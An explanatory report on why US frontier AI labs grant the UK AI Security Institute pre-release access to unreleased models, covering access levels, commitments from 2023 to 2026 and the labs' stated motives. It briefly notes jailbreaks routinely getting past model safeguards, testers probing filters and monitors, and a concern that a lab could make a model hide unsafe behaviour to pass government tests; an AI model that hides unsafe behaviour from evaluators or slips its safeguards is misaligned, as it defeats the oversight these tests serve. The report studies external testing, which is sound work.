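# Why US frontier AI labs gave foreign governments access to unreleased models

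## What pre-release access is, and the four reasons proposed for granting it

Pre-release access is permission for an outside body to test an AI model before the public or paying customers can use it. Since 2023, several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have given this permission to a foreign government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (which is based in London but American-owned) have all let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test some of their models before release. They first promised something similar in 2023, and no British law requires them to continue.

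An unreleased model is one of a lab's most valuable secrets, but there are four obvious reasons a lab might give a government access to one. AISI's specialists may find problems that the lab's own staff miss. A government may know things about hostile states and terrorists that a company can't. Cooperation may earn goodwill from people who could regulate the lab. And a government test may make the lab look good.

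### What a lab hands over

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify access partly by how much of the model's internals a tester can see. The shallowest kind is black-box access, in which the tester sends prompts to a model running on the lab's servers and reads the responses, much as paying customers do after release.

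Through a plain connection of this sort, testers use a model that the lab has trained to refuse harmful requests and surrounded with filters. A tester who asks for help with a pathogen and gets a refusal learns something about the safeguards but very little about what the model knows. A lab can instead supply a helpful-only model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and can also switch off the filters. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access because the tester sees only outputs, but it is much riskier to grant, since a malicious tester could use the model to help carry out a cyberattack.

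The lab can also explain how its safeguards work. At a minimum, it lists the protections in place. It can go further by sharing the thresholds at which its filters intervene and figures on how often they fail, and further still by giving testers direct use of the filters. Testers can then target the weak points instead of searching for them, though the same information would also be very useful to an attacker.

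Grey-box access, as Charnock and colleagues call it, goes deeper and lets testers see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who sends 1,000 prompts and reads only the replies has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A tester who can also read the probabilities can often estimate how rare the answer is without waiting for it to appear. White-box access lets testers see all of the model's internal workings and retrain it however they choose.

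The most extensive form of access is to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds a copy can run and alter the model without the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes full access to the weights in its definition of white-box access. But a lab can allow a lot of internal inspection without handing over a copy, because inspectors can work through an interface while the weights stay on the lab's own machines.

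Labs also decide how much time testers get. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In about a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they have little time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

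### AISI and its American counterpart

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park. It renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and moved it into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026. The institute reports annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, with backgrounds in industry, universities and nonprofit labs. Some of its policy and operations staff come from the national security community. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues.

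AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list the lack of this power among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. In December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to work with the institute rather than ordering them to, and was offering its expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

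The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in the Commerce Department. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, took the name CAISI in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. Its 2025 remit includes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and close work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

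CAISI makes it harder to explain why US labs gave a foreign government access, since a lab that only wanted some government to examine its model could go to CAISI. The UK's AI Security Institute has more funding, which hints that it has more to offer but doesn't show that it is more skilled. The institute records that the two bodies agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, so a lab may cooperate with the British partly to please the US government.

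### What the lab weighs

A lab deciding whether to give AISI access has to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks, and because it isn't obliged to grant access, it can weigh them again for each model.

The first reason is expertise. Outside testers can catch dangerous abilities that a lab's own team overlooked. They can also correct tests that overstate the danger and lead the lab to hold back a safe model. Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce both kinds of mistake. The British government describes the work similarly. In its announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI Minister Kanishka Narayan spoke of working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use.

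A narrower benefit is that governments can share classified knowledge. An intelligence agency may know which groups want a biological weapon and where they keep getting stuck, which a lab's biologists can only guess at. If a model could help those groups get past that point, the lab needs to know, and only a government can tell it.

One proposed reason for granting access is to earn goodwill that could influence future laws. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A cooperative lab might hope for a lighter or later law, or a chance to help draft it.

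One proposed reason is reputation. Charnock and colleagues list trust from governments, regulators and customers among a company's main benefits from outside testing. A lab can mention the test in its system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe tests, risks and safeguards. A bank worried about using the model would find a government's examination more reassuring than the lab's own.

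Granting access also has drawbacks for the labs. A longer test can delay a release, and rivals launch every few weeks. Staff also have to set up accounts, answer questions and monitor the testing.

Outside testing also creates a risk of leaks. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. Their study, which Google supported, does not cover government testers, but stolen login details pose the same risk whoever employs the tester. Charnock and colleagues add that a tester who works with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This concern applies to AISI because it tests the models of direct competitors.

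Bad publicity is a real danger for labs, but AISI reduces it by leaving models unnamed, so that a poor result embarrasses the industry and not a particular company. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations that AISI had published, compared with 22 models it had tested and not named. All 22 were vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

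If a lab gives one government access, others may ask for it too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI, including France and Japan, and a lab that has given the UK access would need a reason to refuse them. Finally, the lab's own government may object to the arrangement. This happened in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them, as Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

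### What each reason predicts

A fifth possible reason is that the people who run these companies may be worried about what they are building and want somebody else to check it. Some of them have said so for years. Ilott and Leung recall in *Our First Year* that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was urging governments to take the risks of AI seriously around the time AISI began. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included testing, auditing and independent evaluators among his principles for AI legislation in a November 2026 essay, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A company trying to avoid a law would be unlikely to ask for one, but asking doesn't prove sincerity, because a law that requires testing burdens a company least if it already tests.

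If one of the five were the main reason, the pattern of cooperation ought to look roughly like this:

| Main reason | Which governments get access | Which companies cooperate | What the lab does with the results | What would end the cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist expertise | Those with the best testers, whatever their market or legal powers | Those with gaps in their own testing | Fixes the flaws and sends the next model earlier | In-house or private testers who are just as good |
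| Classified threat knowledge | The US first, then close intelligence allies | Those whose models come near to real use in weapons or cyberattacks | Changes its safeguards in a few sensitive fields and explains little in public | The same knowledge from US agencies, or a breakdown of trust between allies |
| Regulatory goodwill | Those with large markets and strict rules, in force or on the way | Those with most to lose from regulation there | Does enough to keep officials content | A harsh law despite cooperation, or no prospect of any law |
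| Reputation | Those whose approval impresses customers and the press | Those that sell themselves as safe | Advertises the test and resists publication of bad results | An embarrassing report, or rivals who skip the test and lose nothing |
| Leaders' own concern | Any competent tester, even one with no power or market | Those whose leaders warned of the risks before it paid to | Delays or withholds a model after a bad result, at its own expense | New leaders, or a race in which they feel they can't afford caution |

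Expertise and sincere concern are among the harder rows to tell apart, because both lead a lab to fix what the testers find. Any sensible company will patch a filter if someone points out the hole, so an inexpensive fix like that doesn't show which reason applies. A fix that means giving up weeks of sales might point to sincere concern, since it takes a stronger motive.

Expertise and classified knowledge are also hard to separate, since the same government scientist may supply both. One way to distinguish them is to compare the government's findings with those of private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. If private evaluators find the same problems without classified knowledge, then finding those problems didn't require it.

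A lab might grant access to win goodwill from a government that can already punish it, such as the European Union, whose AI Act allows for fines. Or it might seek goodwill from a government that hasn't yet decided whether to legislate, such as the UK, in the hope that it never does. The second motive is more plausible for AISI but harder to test, because the absence of a law doesn't show whether the labs prevented it or nobody was going to pass it.

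The depth of access is also a clue to a lab's reasons. A lab that only wants to say a government tested its model can offer basic access for a few days, while one that wants to learn something has reason to provide the helpful-only version, explain its safeguards and allow more time. The short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore looks a bit like a formality, though a lab in a hurry would also allow only a few days, and AISI can learn a fair amount quickly by rerunning tests it built for earlier models.

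### Why the motive is hard to establish

Much of the record is secret. When Narayan announced in October 2026 that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not all the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Anthropic gave no explanation for not sharing the latest version of its Mythos model with AISI, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. However, AISI's director later told MPs what the company had said to him about who could use the model.

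The people who explain why labs grant access have an interest in the answer. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind in October 2026 about how they work with AISI. No company was going to tell Parliament that it cooperates for the publicity. AISI isn't neutral either, because it needs the labs to keep granting access, and its standing in Whitehall depends on the belief that they work with it for its skill.

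Even if every document were available, there might be no single reason why a lab granted access. One test can bring the lab a bug report, a warning from the intelligence services, a minister's goodwill and a favorable line in the system card. The safety team may want the test for the bug report, and the policy team for the minister's goodwill. In that case, it makes sense to ask which reason the lab could lose and still cooperate.

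Several kinds of evidence bear on why the labs granted access. The negotiations of 2023 and 2024 can show what labs refused to give, and so which drawbacks they took seriously. The agreements and public statements can show what each side promised and how the companies wanted to present it, but they are weak evidence of motive. Test results are better evidence. If AISI found problems the labs had missed, and the labs changed their models as a result, then its expertise was real, even if the labs also had other motives. Comparisons between governments can separate the effect of skill from that of market size and legal power, and comparisons between companies can show whether those that cooperate less have less to gain or more to hide. The closest thing to an experiment came in autumn 2026, when Washington's displeasure suddenly became a strong reason not to cooperate and then, according to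 The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), went away.

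## What governments asked for and what labs refused, 2023–2024

Before AISI existed, the labs had already promised the British government access to their models. On 24 May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they politely discussed what AI could do for the British economy, and then Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a statement comparing the dangers of AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to let British officials test his company's latest models before release, and no other country had a similar agreement. The officials worked for a task force that the government had set up a month earlier, modeled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit.

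In the joint statement issued that day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the three chief executives agreed to work closely with the task force, which had £100 million in initial funding. The statement doesn't mention access to models. The evidence that they promised more at the meeting is TIME's account, published more than a year and a half later, but that account is consistent with Sunak's announcement of a deal within three weeks of the meeting.

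In his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June 2023, Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Early access would presumably mean testing a model before its public release, but priority access could mean as little as getting a model already on sale ahead of other customers. Because the commitment says "or", a lab could literally keep it without ever giving the government access to an unreleased model.

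According to TIME, the government had negotiated that phrase with the labs without settling any technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant. For *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, Morrison asked all three companies how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, and it didn't explain the access but said that it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating.

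The labs can't have made this promise for the government's technical skill, since it had almost none. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to run the task force, the government's technology department employed one AI researcher, as he recalled in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). A lab might have expected the government to gain the skill later, but in 2023 that depended on whether its hiring plan would succeed.

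Sunak had influence over future rules. He said in the London speech that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He also had intelligence agencies, though neither account of the Downing Street meeting includes an offer to share what the agencies knew. And three men who had just warned the world about AI would have found it awkward to tell a prime minister that he couldn't check their models, even if they hadn't meant the warning.

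### Model weights and logs

The government then asked for the model weights. With its own copy of a model, it could have run prompts on secure government computers without the lab seeing them.

The labs would not consider giving governments their model weights, according to TIME. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft by hostile actors. A copy on a government computer would give thieves a second target, and the lab would have to trust somebody else to guard it. Giving weights to one government would also make it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones.

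The UK dropped its request for model weights for two reasons. Officials realized that the tests they had in mind would work through a chat interface, and they privately conceded that asking for the weights had been a mistake. They also concluded that a fight was too risky, because they needed the labs' cooperation to test anything at all.

The first reason is sound but incomplete. Even in January 2025, AISI lacked the infrastructure and the right expertise to examine a frontier model's weights, so a copy in 2023 would probably have sat unused. But Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that some of the experiments needed to rule out dangers could be done only at the labs, at least with the access AISI had then. He added that the institute would ask again, "more intensely", if it came to need the weights.

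The refusal shows that the labs valued British goodwill less than keeping control of their weights. It is also weak evidence against the idea that they gave access to learn from classified knowledge of threats. A lab that badly wanted to know whether its model could help a real weapons program had some reason to want the model on secure government hardware, where officials could test this directly. None of the labs wanted that enough to hand over a copy, although the risk of theft could outweigh even a strong interest in the answer.

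Testing through a chat interface meant that every question would pass through the lab's servers, where employees could read it. Some researchers worried that a company could use what it saw to make its model hide unsafe behavior and pass the test. The UK wanted assurances, and the two sides reached a compromise. The labs would keep no logs of the government's tests and wouldn't require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers would replace any classified information in their prompts with harmless substitutes.

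This was a significant concession. Companies use logs to detect stolen accounts and people using a model to plan an attack, and anonymity makes a rogue tester harder to trace. Logs would also have given each lab a record of the government's questions, which its own safety team could have reused. A lab that wanted British expertise above all else therefore had reason to insist on keeping logs, but the labs agreed to rely on whatever findings the testers chose to share.

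One possible reason the labs granted accounts but refused to hand over files is that a lab can quickly close an account if it stops trusting the tester, but can't take back a copied file.

### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

The next round of promises came on 2 November 2023 at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, where leaders from ten countries and the European Union met ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. As chair, the UK government issued the resulting statement, *Safety Testing* (2023).

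The participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI within their countries" to test the next generation of models together. Developers have a "responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing". Governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", and these tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed".

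This wording did not oblige any company to give an unreleased model to anyone. The government's role also covered models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI and Anthropic meant the United States. Britain could take part, where appropriate, as another government with "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Another sentence preserved every government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models used in its country. Of the three labs that had made the June promise, only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, developed models that Britain could plausibly claim as its own to test.

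The statement also gave the labs a new reason for caution, because governments planned to share their test results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so securely. A lab that let one government look for weaknesses might therefore reveal them to several.

British ministers described the same meeting in much firmer terms. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing". "Appropriate" is vague, and an independent tester needn't be a government. But in another passage the UK "welcomed commitments" from the companies present to work with AISI on testing before deployment. Ministers repeated both points to MPs a week later in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

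In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" and welcomed the companies' decision to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". In the UK government press release that followed, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called the agreement "historic".

The companies were more careful about what they promised. The UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes seven of their leaders, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. All seven welcome the institute or its work, and most look forward to working with it. None of them promises access to an unreleased model, and the government would surely have included such a promise if it had one.

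Some people have concluded that the labs never made a firm promise. After the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* accused the labs of breaking their word, readers argued about it in the comments. One suspected that the supposed agreement was just the Bletchley testing statement, which contains no specific commitments. Another thought that the labs had probably made a verbal or handshake agreement, and that they had violated its spirit without breaking any specific written commitment.

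The skeptics are right about the Bletchley statement, but they overlook Sunak's announcement in June 2023. The labs had negotiated its wording, Sunak named three of them in public, and Anthropic responded that it supported his work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* also dates the commitment to before the summit, and lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having promised pre-release access. Meta, Amazon, Inflection, Mistral and xAI aren't on either list, so the case that they promised anything depends on what happened at Bletchley.

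The companies' behavior the following winter also suggests that they thought they had agreed to something. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that the companies wanted to know how long AISI's tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. People close to the companies stressed that they had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of a test. These were complaints about the terms of a deal, and companies that had never made one could simply have said so. Hogarth replied that companies had agreed to government testing before release and that AISI was putting this into practice.

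At least three labs probably made a promise, but nobody had defined what would count as keeping it. A lab that skipped AISI's tests would disappoint the British government but would not violate the published agreement.

### Missed tests in early 2024

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access to models for testing before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it first.

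Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". People at other labs mentioned the risks of leaking trade secrets and slowing releases. Meta argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules.

Clark didn't deny the promise or object to the principle. The difficulties were real, even if "difficult" may also have meant "inconvenient". A lab may still be adjusting a model shortly before launch, so the two sides have to choose a version to test. They also have to agree in advance what a bad result would mean, or a result that arrives the day before launch is of little use. The companies had been asking about that in February. The British government answered only that it would share findings "as appropriate" and expected developers to take any relevant action before launch. Clark also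 told Politico that Anthropic was working with AISI on how such tests might be done.

The Center for AI Safety concluded, more harshly, that companies won't reliably keep safety promises that conflict with their business interests. The release of Claude 3 partly supports this. Anthropic's leaders had warned about AI as loudly as anyone, yet the company released a major model without the test. Their concern, if sincere, wasn't strong enough to make them wait for an institute that was still building its tests.

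AISI's inexperience partly excuses the labs, since the headline results in its first technical blog post came from an exercise in April 2024, after Claude 3 was out. But Google DeepMind had managed to cooperate even earlier. Three people later told TIME that AISI had tested Gemini Ultra before its release. This was probably the test AISI described in May 2024, when it said it had tested one unnamed frontier model before deployment. If so, AISI's account agrees with Politico's that one lab had given it access before release.

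Two of the proposed reasons, expertise and publicity, don't explain the Gemini Ultra test well. AISI had little expertise to offer at that stage, and two of TIME's sources said the test found no significant new risks. Google got no publicity from the test either, because it went unreported until TIME wrote about it in January 2025. A wish to stay on good terms with the government of the UK, where DeepMind has its headquarters, explains the test better, as does Hassabis's own concern about AI.

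In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published in May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called AISI's reported trouble in getting access, "if accurate, a major concern". It warned that releasing models without the promised assessment would undermine the institute's mission. Sunak had presented this access as settled at Bletchley, but the government later responded that it was still working to secure access agreements with developers, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

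### The first documented tests

Anthropic was the first lab to share its models. It was already sharing some of them with AISI by the end of August 2024, according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*.

Late that year, pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became public. TIME reported that both companies acknowledged AISI's tests in documents accompanying the launches. The British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Claude and found it better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. They also found that jailbreaks could "routinely" get around its safeguards.

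Testing before release was still uncommon. Ilott and Leung counted 16 models that AISI evaluated in its first year, and TIME could confirm that at least three of the tests took place before launch.

AISI had also changed since Bletchley. By May 2024, it had more than 30 technical researchers, had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the labs, and had released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, for anyone to use. In November, Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI could now run several testing exercises at once, quickly and rigorously, and that this was why OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic worked with it. As the institute's director and chief technology officer, they had an interest in saying so. But they also reported that some of the leading AI developers were using Inspect, which is better evidence, since a company has little reason to adopt a government's software unless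 it works. Speed mattered as well, because a team that can finish in days is much less likely to delay a launch.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a normally non-binding memorandum of understanding with the American institute that gave it early access to their major new models. The British and American institutes had already agreed to work together, so one joint exercise could now satisfy both governments. Labs also no longer had to explain why they were showing a foreign government a model their own government hadn't seen.

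This probably mattered more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Anthropic was already sharing models with AISI when it signed with the Americans, while the first known British test of an OpenAI model came after OpenAI had signed.

There is less evidence about the labs' own procedures. Seven of the companies had published safety policies just before Bletchley, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. A company that already stops to test a model before launch can let outsiders test it at the same time. That would have dealt with some of Clark's difficulties, but this explanation is a guess about how the labs worked internally.

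Labour won the British election in the summer of 2024 after promising "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The labs may have cooperated to influence future laws, which would fit the timing, but bad publicity is at least as good an explanation. Sunak's government had already been talking about "future binding requirements" in February, according to Gale, and Anthropic still released Claude 3 without a British test. Politico and the MPs had criticized the labs in April and May, and the labs could easily reply with a line about government testing in their launch documents.

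A desire for classified knowledge explains the long gap between promise and tests least well. Britain's intelligence agencies existed throughout, so if the labs had mainly wanted what the agencies knew, they had no reason to wait until 2024. A desire for AISI's expertise can explain the delay, since AISI had to build that expertise first, but not why the labs made the promise when the government's technology department had one AI researcher. Regulatory goodwill and reputation explain the promise more easily, because the labs could agree with a prime minister without giving anything up until there was a model to hand over. By late 2024, keeping the promise had become easier, and AISI had more to offer in return.

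## What the companies signed and said, and what a government test does for their reputation

The labs were letting AISI test their models before they had written agreements with Britain. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent department. Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI itself in May 2026. The three memoranda cover public services, science and economic growth at much greater length than testing, and none explicitly commits the company to giving Britain access to a model before its release.

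### What the agreements promise

Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and AISI "will continue their research collaboration" on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. OpenAI committed to even less in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which says its work with AISI "may" grow to include a program for sharing technical information. Only Google DeepMind promised access, agreeing in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". This resembles Sunak's June 2023 phrase, "early or priority access", but omits "early", so it needn't mean access before launch.

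Microsoft announced its agreement with the AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, and AISI announced it in *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. They plan to jointly test Microsoft's models and safeguards, but neither announcement mentions access before release.

| Company and date | Work with AISI | What else it covers | Legal force |
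|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research on capabilities and security risks | Online public services, science, start-ups, AI supply chains, data on how people use AI | Voluntary, not binding |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible expansion of the existing partnership | AI tools for civil servants and small businesses, data centers, possible projects in justice, defense and education | Voluntary, not binding |
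| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority technical access to frontier models, joint research | Gemini for government departments and English schools, automated laboratories, early use of science tools by British researchers | Voluntary, not binding, lasts 36 months |
| Microsoft, May 2026 | Joint work on tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards | Research on how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations | Not mentioned in either announcement |

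The detailed terms for testing must be somewhere other than the memoranda. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions "respective agreements" with the two institutes, under which both tested the company's safeguards before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Dataconomy (2024) dated a deal between OpenAI and AISI to June 2024, two months before OpenAI signed with the American institute. So a memorandum without an access clause doesn't show that a lab refused access, and the memoranda are better evidence of what each side wanted the public to read.

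### Testing and business in one document

Both sides mostly wanted the public to read about growth. OpenAI (2025) presented its memorandum as a partnership to spread AI through the British economy, and put AISI last among the three areas it covered. The company also said Britain was one of its top three markets for both paid subscribers and developers who build on its models. Anthropic opened its announcement with public services and mentioned AISI near the end. It then listed public bodies that already used its model Claude, including the European Parliament and Swindon Borough Council.

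DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant would start by helping people find work and training. Anthropic described the project as building on the memorandum.

All three labs had let AISI test models before they signed the memoranda, so they can't have started giving access in return for them. The memoranda could still encourage the labs to continue, because a company that hopes to sell to a government has a reason not to annoy it.

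DSIT seems to have foreseen that taking part might look like a way to win government contracts. Under its memorandum with Google DeepMind, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for contracts. The other two memoranda have a shorter sentence that leaves future purchases open. These clauses protect rival bidders, but a company may still worry that officials will remember a refusal.

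The labs' motives are harder to separate because DSIT had several roles. In 2025, it was AISI's parent department, a buyer of AI for public services and the natural department to draft the AI law Labour had promised. Peter Kyle, the minister who signed with Anthropic and OpenAI, oversaw all three roles. A lab that sought his goodwill might have been thinking about sales, legislation or both.

Another explanation is that officials liked to put everything about AI into one package. Six weeks before the OpenAI memorandum, DSIT published its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025), an agreement with a chip company about communications networks and university research. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, an agreement with the UK, puts exports of American and British chips, data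 centers and models in the same list as cooperation between CAISI and AISI. Microsoft's agreement with AISI came without any published commercial terms, but Microsoft has sold software to governments for decades and had little need for an introduction to them.

The British government also wanted investment from the companies. When it announced the Google DeepMind memorandum, DSIT (2025) said its technology pact with Washington had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone. Ministers seeking that much investment are poorly placed to threaten the investors with strict laws. This makes it less likely that labs give access to their models mainly because they fear British regulation, but it is consistent with their wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

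Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raises the suspicion that OpenAI wants regulators to depend on its products so that they favor the company when they make policy. This is plausible, but the strategy would work just as well without AISI, because a department that does its work with ChatGPT will depend on it whether or not anybody tested the model first.

### The reasons the companies give

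The main public account of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) work came from the companies it had tested. OpenAI and Anthropic published their fullest explanations on the same day, 12 September 2025. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* followed, with a few paragraphs that sent readers to the companies' pages.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cite the governments' expertise first. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) credits the two governments with deep knowledge of machine learning, national security and metrology (the science of measurement). Anthropic mentions cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling (working out who might attack and how). Microsoft goes further, writing that the expertise needed to test for national security risks is "uniquely held" by bodies like CAISI and AISI and the agencies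 they work with.

The depth of the access is a good reason to believe the companies, since publicity alone wouldn't have required it. OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) helpful-only models and unreleased versions of its safeguards. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous requests, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. OpenAI and AISI staff met about once a week from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August. Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection, from none to full, along with a list of known weaknesses and the live scores from its filters. Its staff were in touch with the testers daily at critical times. AISI confirmed that both companies had shared tools and safeguard details that weren't public.

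OpenAI and Anthropic also described repairs they had made because of the results, which suggests that they were getting useful work from the testers.

Microsoft's "uniquely" is too strong. OpenAI wrote that its biological safeguards had gone through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, some of it with other outside partners. Anthropic lists the private evaluator METR next to AISI and CAISI on a page about its voluntary commitments. It also gets reports from bug bounty programs, which pay members of the public to find flaws, though it says specialist teams are better at finding complicated ones. So the labs could have valued AISI's skill without depending on it.

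The phrase "national security expertise" could cover both scientific skill and classified knowledge. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that government testers have national security information that labs lack. But someone skilled at attacking AI systems could have found, without classified information, the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025. Neither company gave an example of classified information that had helped it, though they could not have published one.

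None of the companies wrote that it hoped for lighter regulation. OpenAI came closest when it said that the work lets it show governments the state of the technology, which helps them develop "technically-grounded best practices" that speed up innovation. A government that learns about AI from OpenAI is probably more likely to write rules that OpenAI can accept. The company may also reasonably believe that informed rules are better for everybody.

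The companies were open about wanting trust. Microsoft called rigorous testing essential to building confidence in AI, and OpenAI listed wider adoption of AI among the results of its work with the two institutes. These statements are easy to believe because the companies acknowledged a commercial benefit that they would have left out if they were trying to look noble.

Sincere concern is the hardest reason to judge. Anthropic called work with outside experts critical to preventing harmful misuse and encouraged more companies to join in. In 2024 its co-founder Jack Clark called testing before deployment a nice idea but very difficult to implement. He has since described third-party testing as "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", according to CEPA. He may have been sincere both times, since much of the difficulty had gone by 2025. But a company that stops for tests also gains if its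 rivals have to stop too. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI described a release that it had delayed or canceled because of AISI's findings, which would have been much stronger evidence of concern.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have also backed AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026, the project had £27 million from all its backers, according to AISI. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, told Computer Weekly that no single organization would solve the hardest problems and that the field needed independent teams. Support for a research fund is more convincing than praise in a blog post, but it also means that companies AISI tests help support one of its programs, which makes AISI's approval slightly less convincing to a skeptical customer.

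### What AISI refuses to certify

AISI has never offered its approval. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, wrote that it didn't aim to designate any system as "safe". It did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate, and it took no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. That October, the AI Security Institute added that the science was too new for outside evaluations to work as certification. In November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses the safety of a model.

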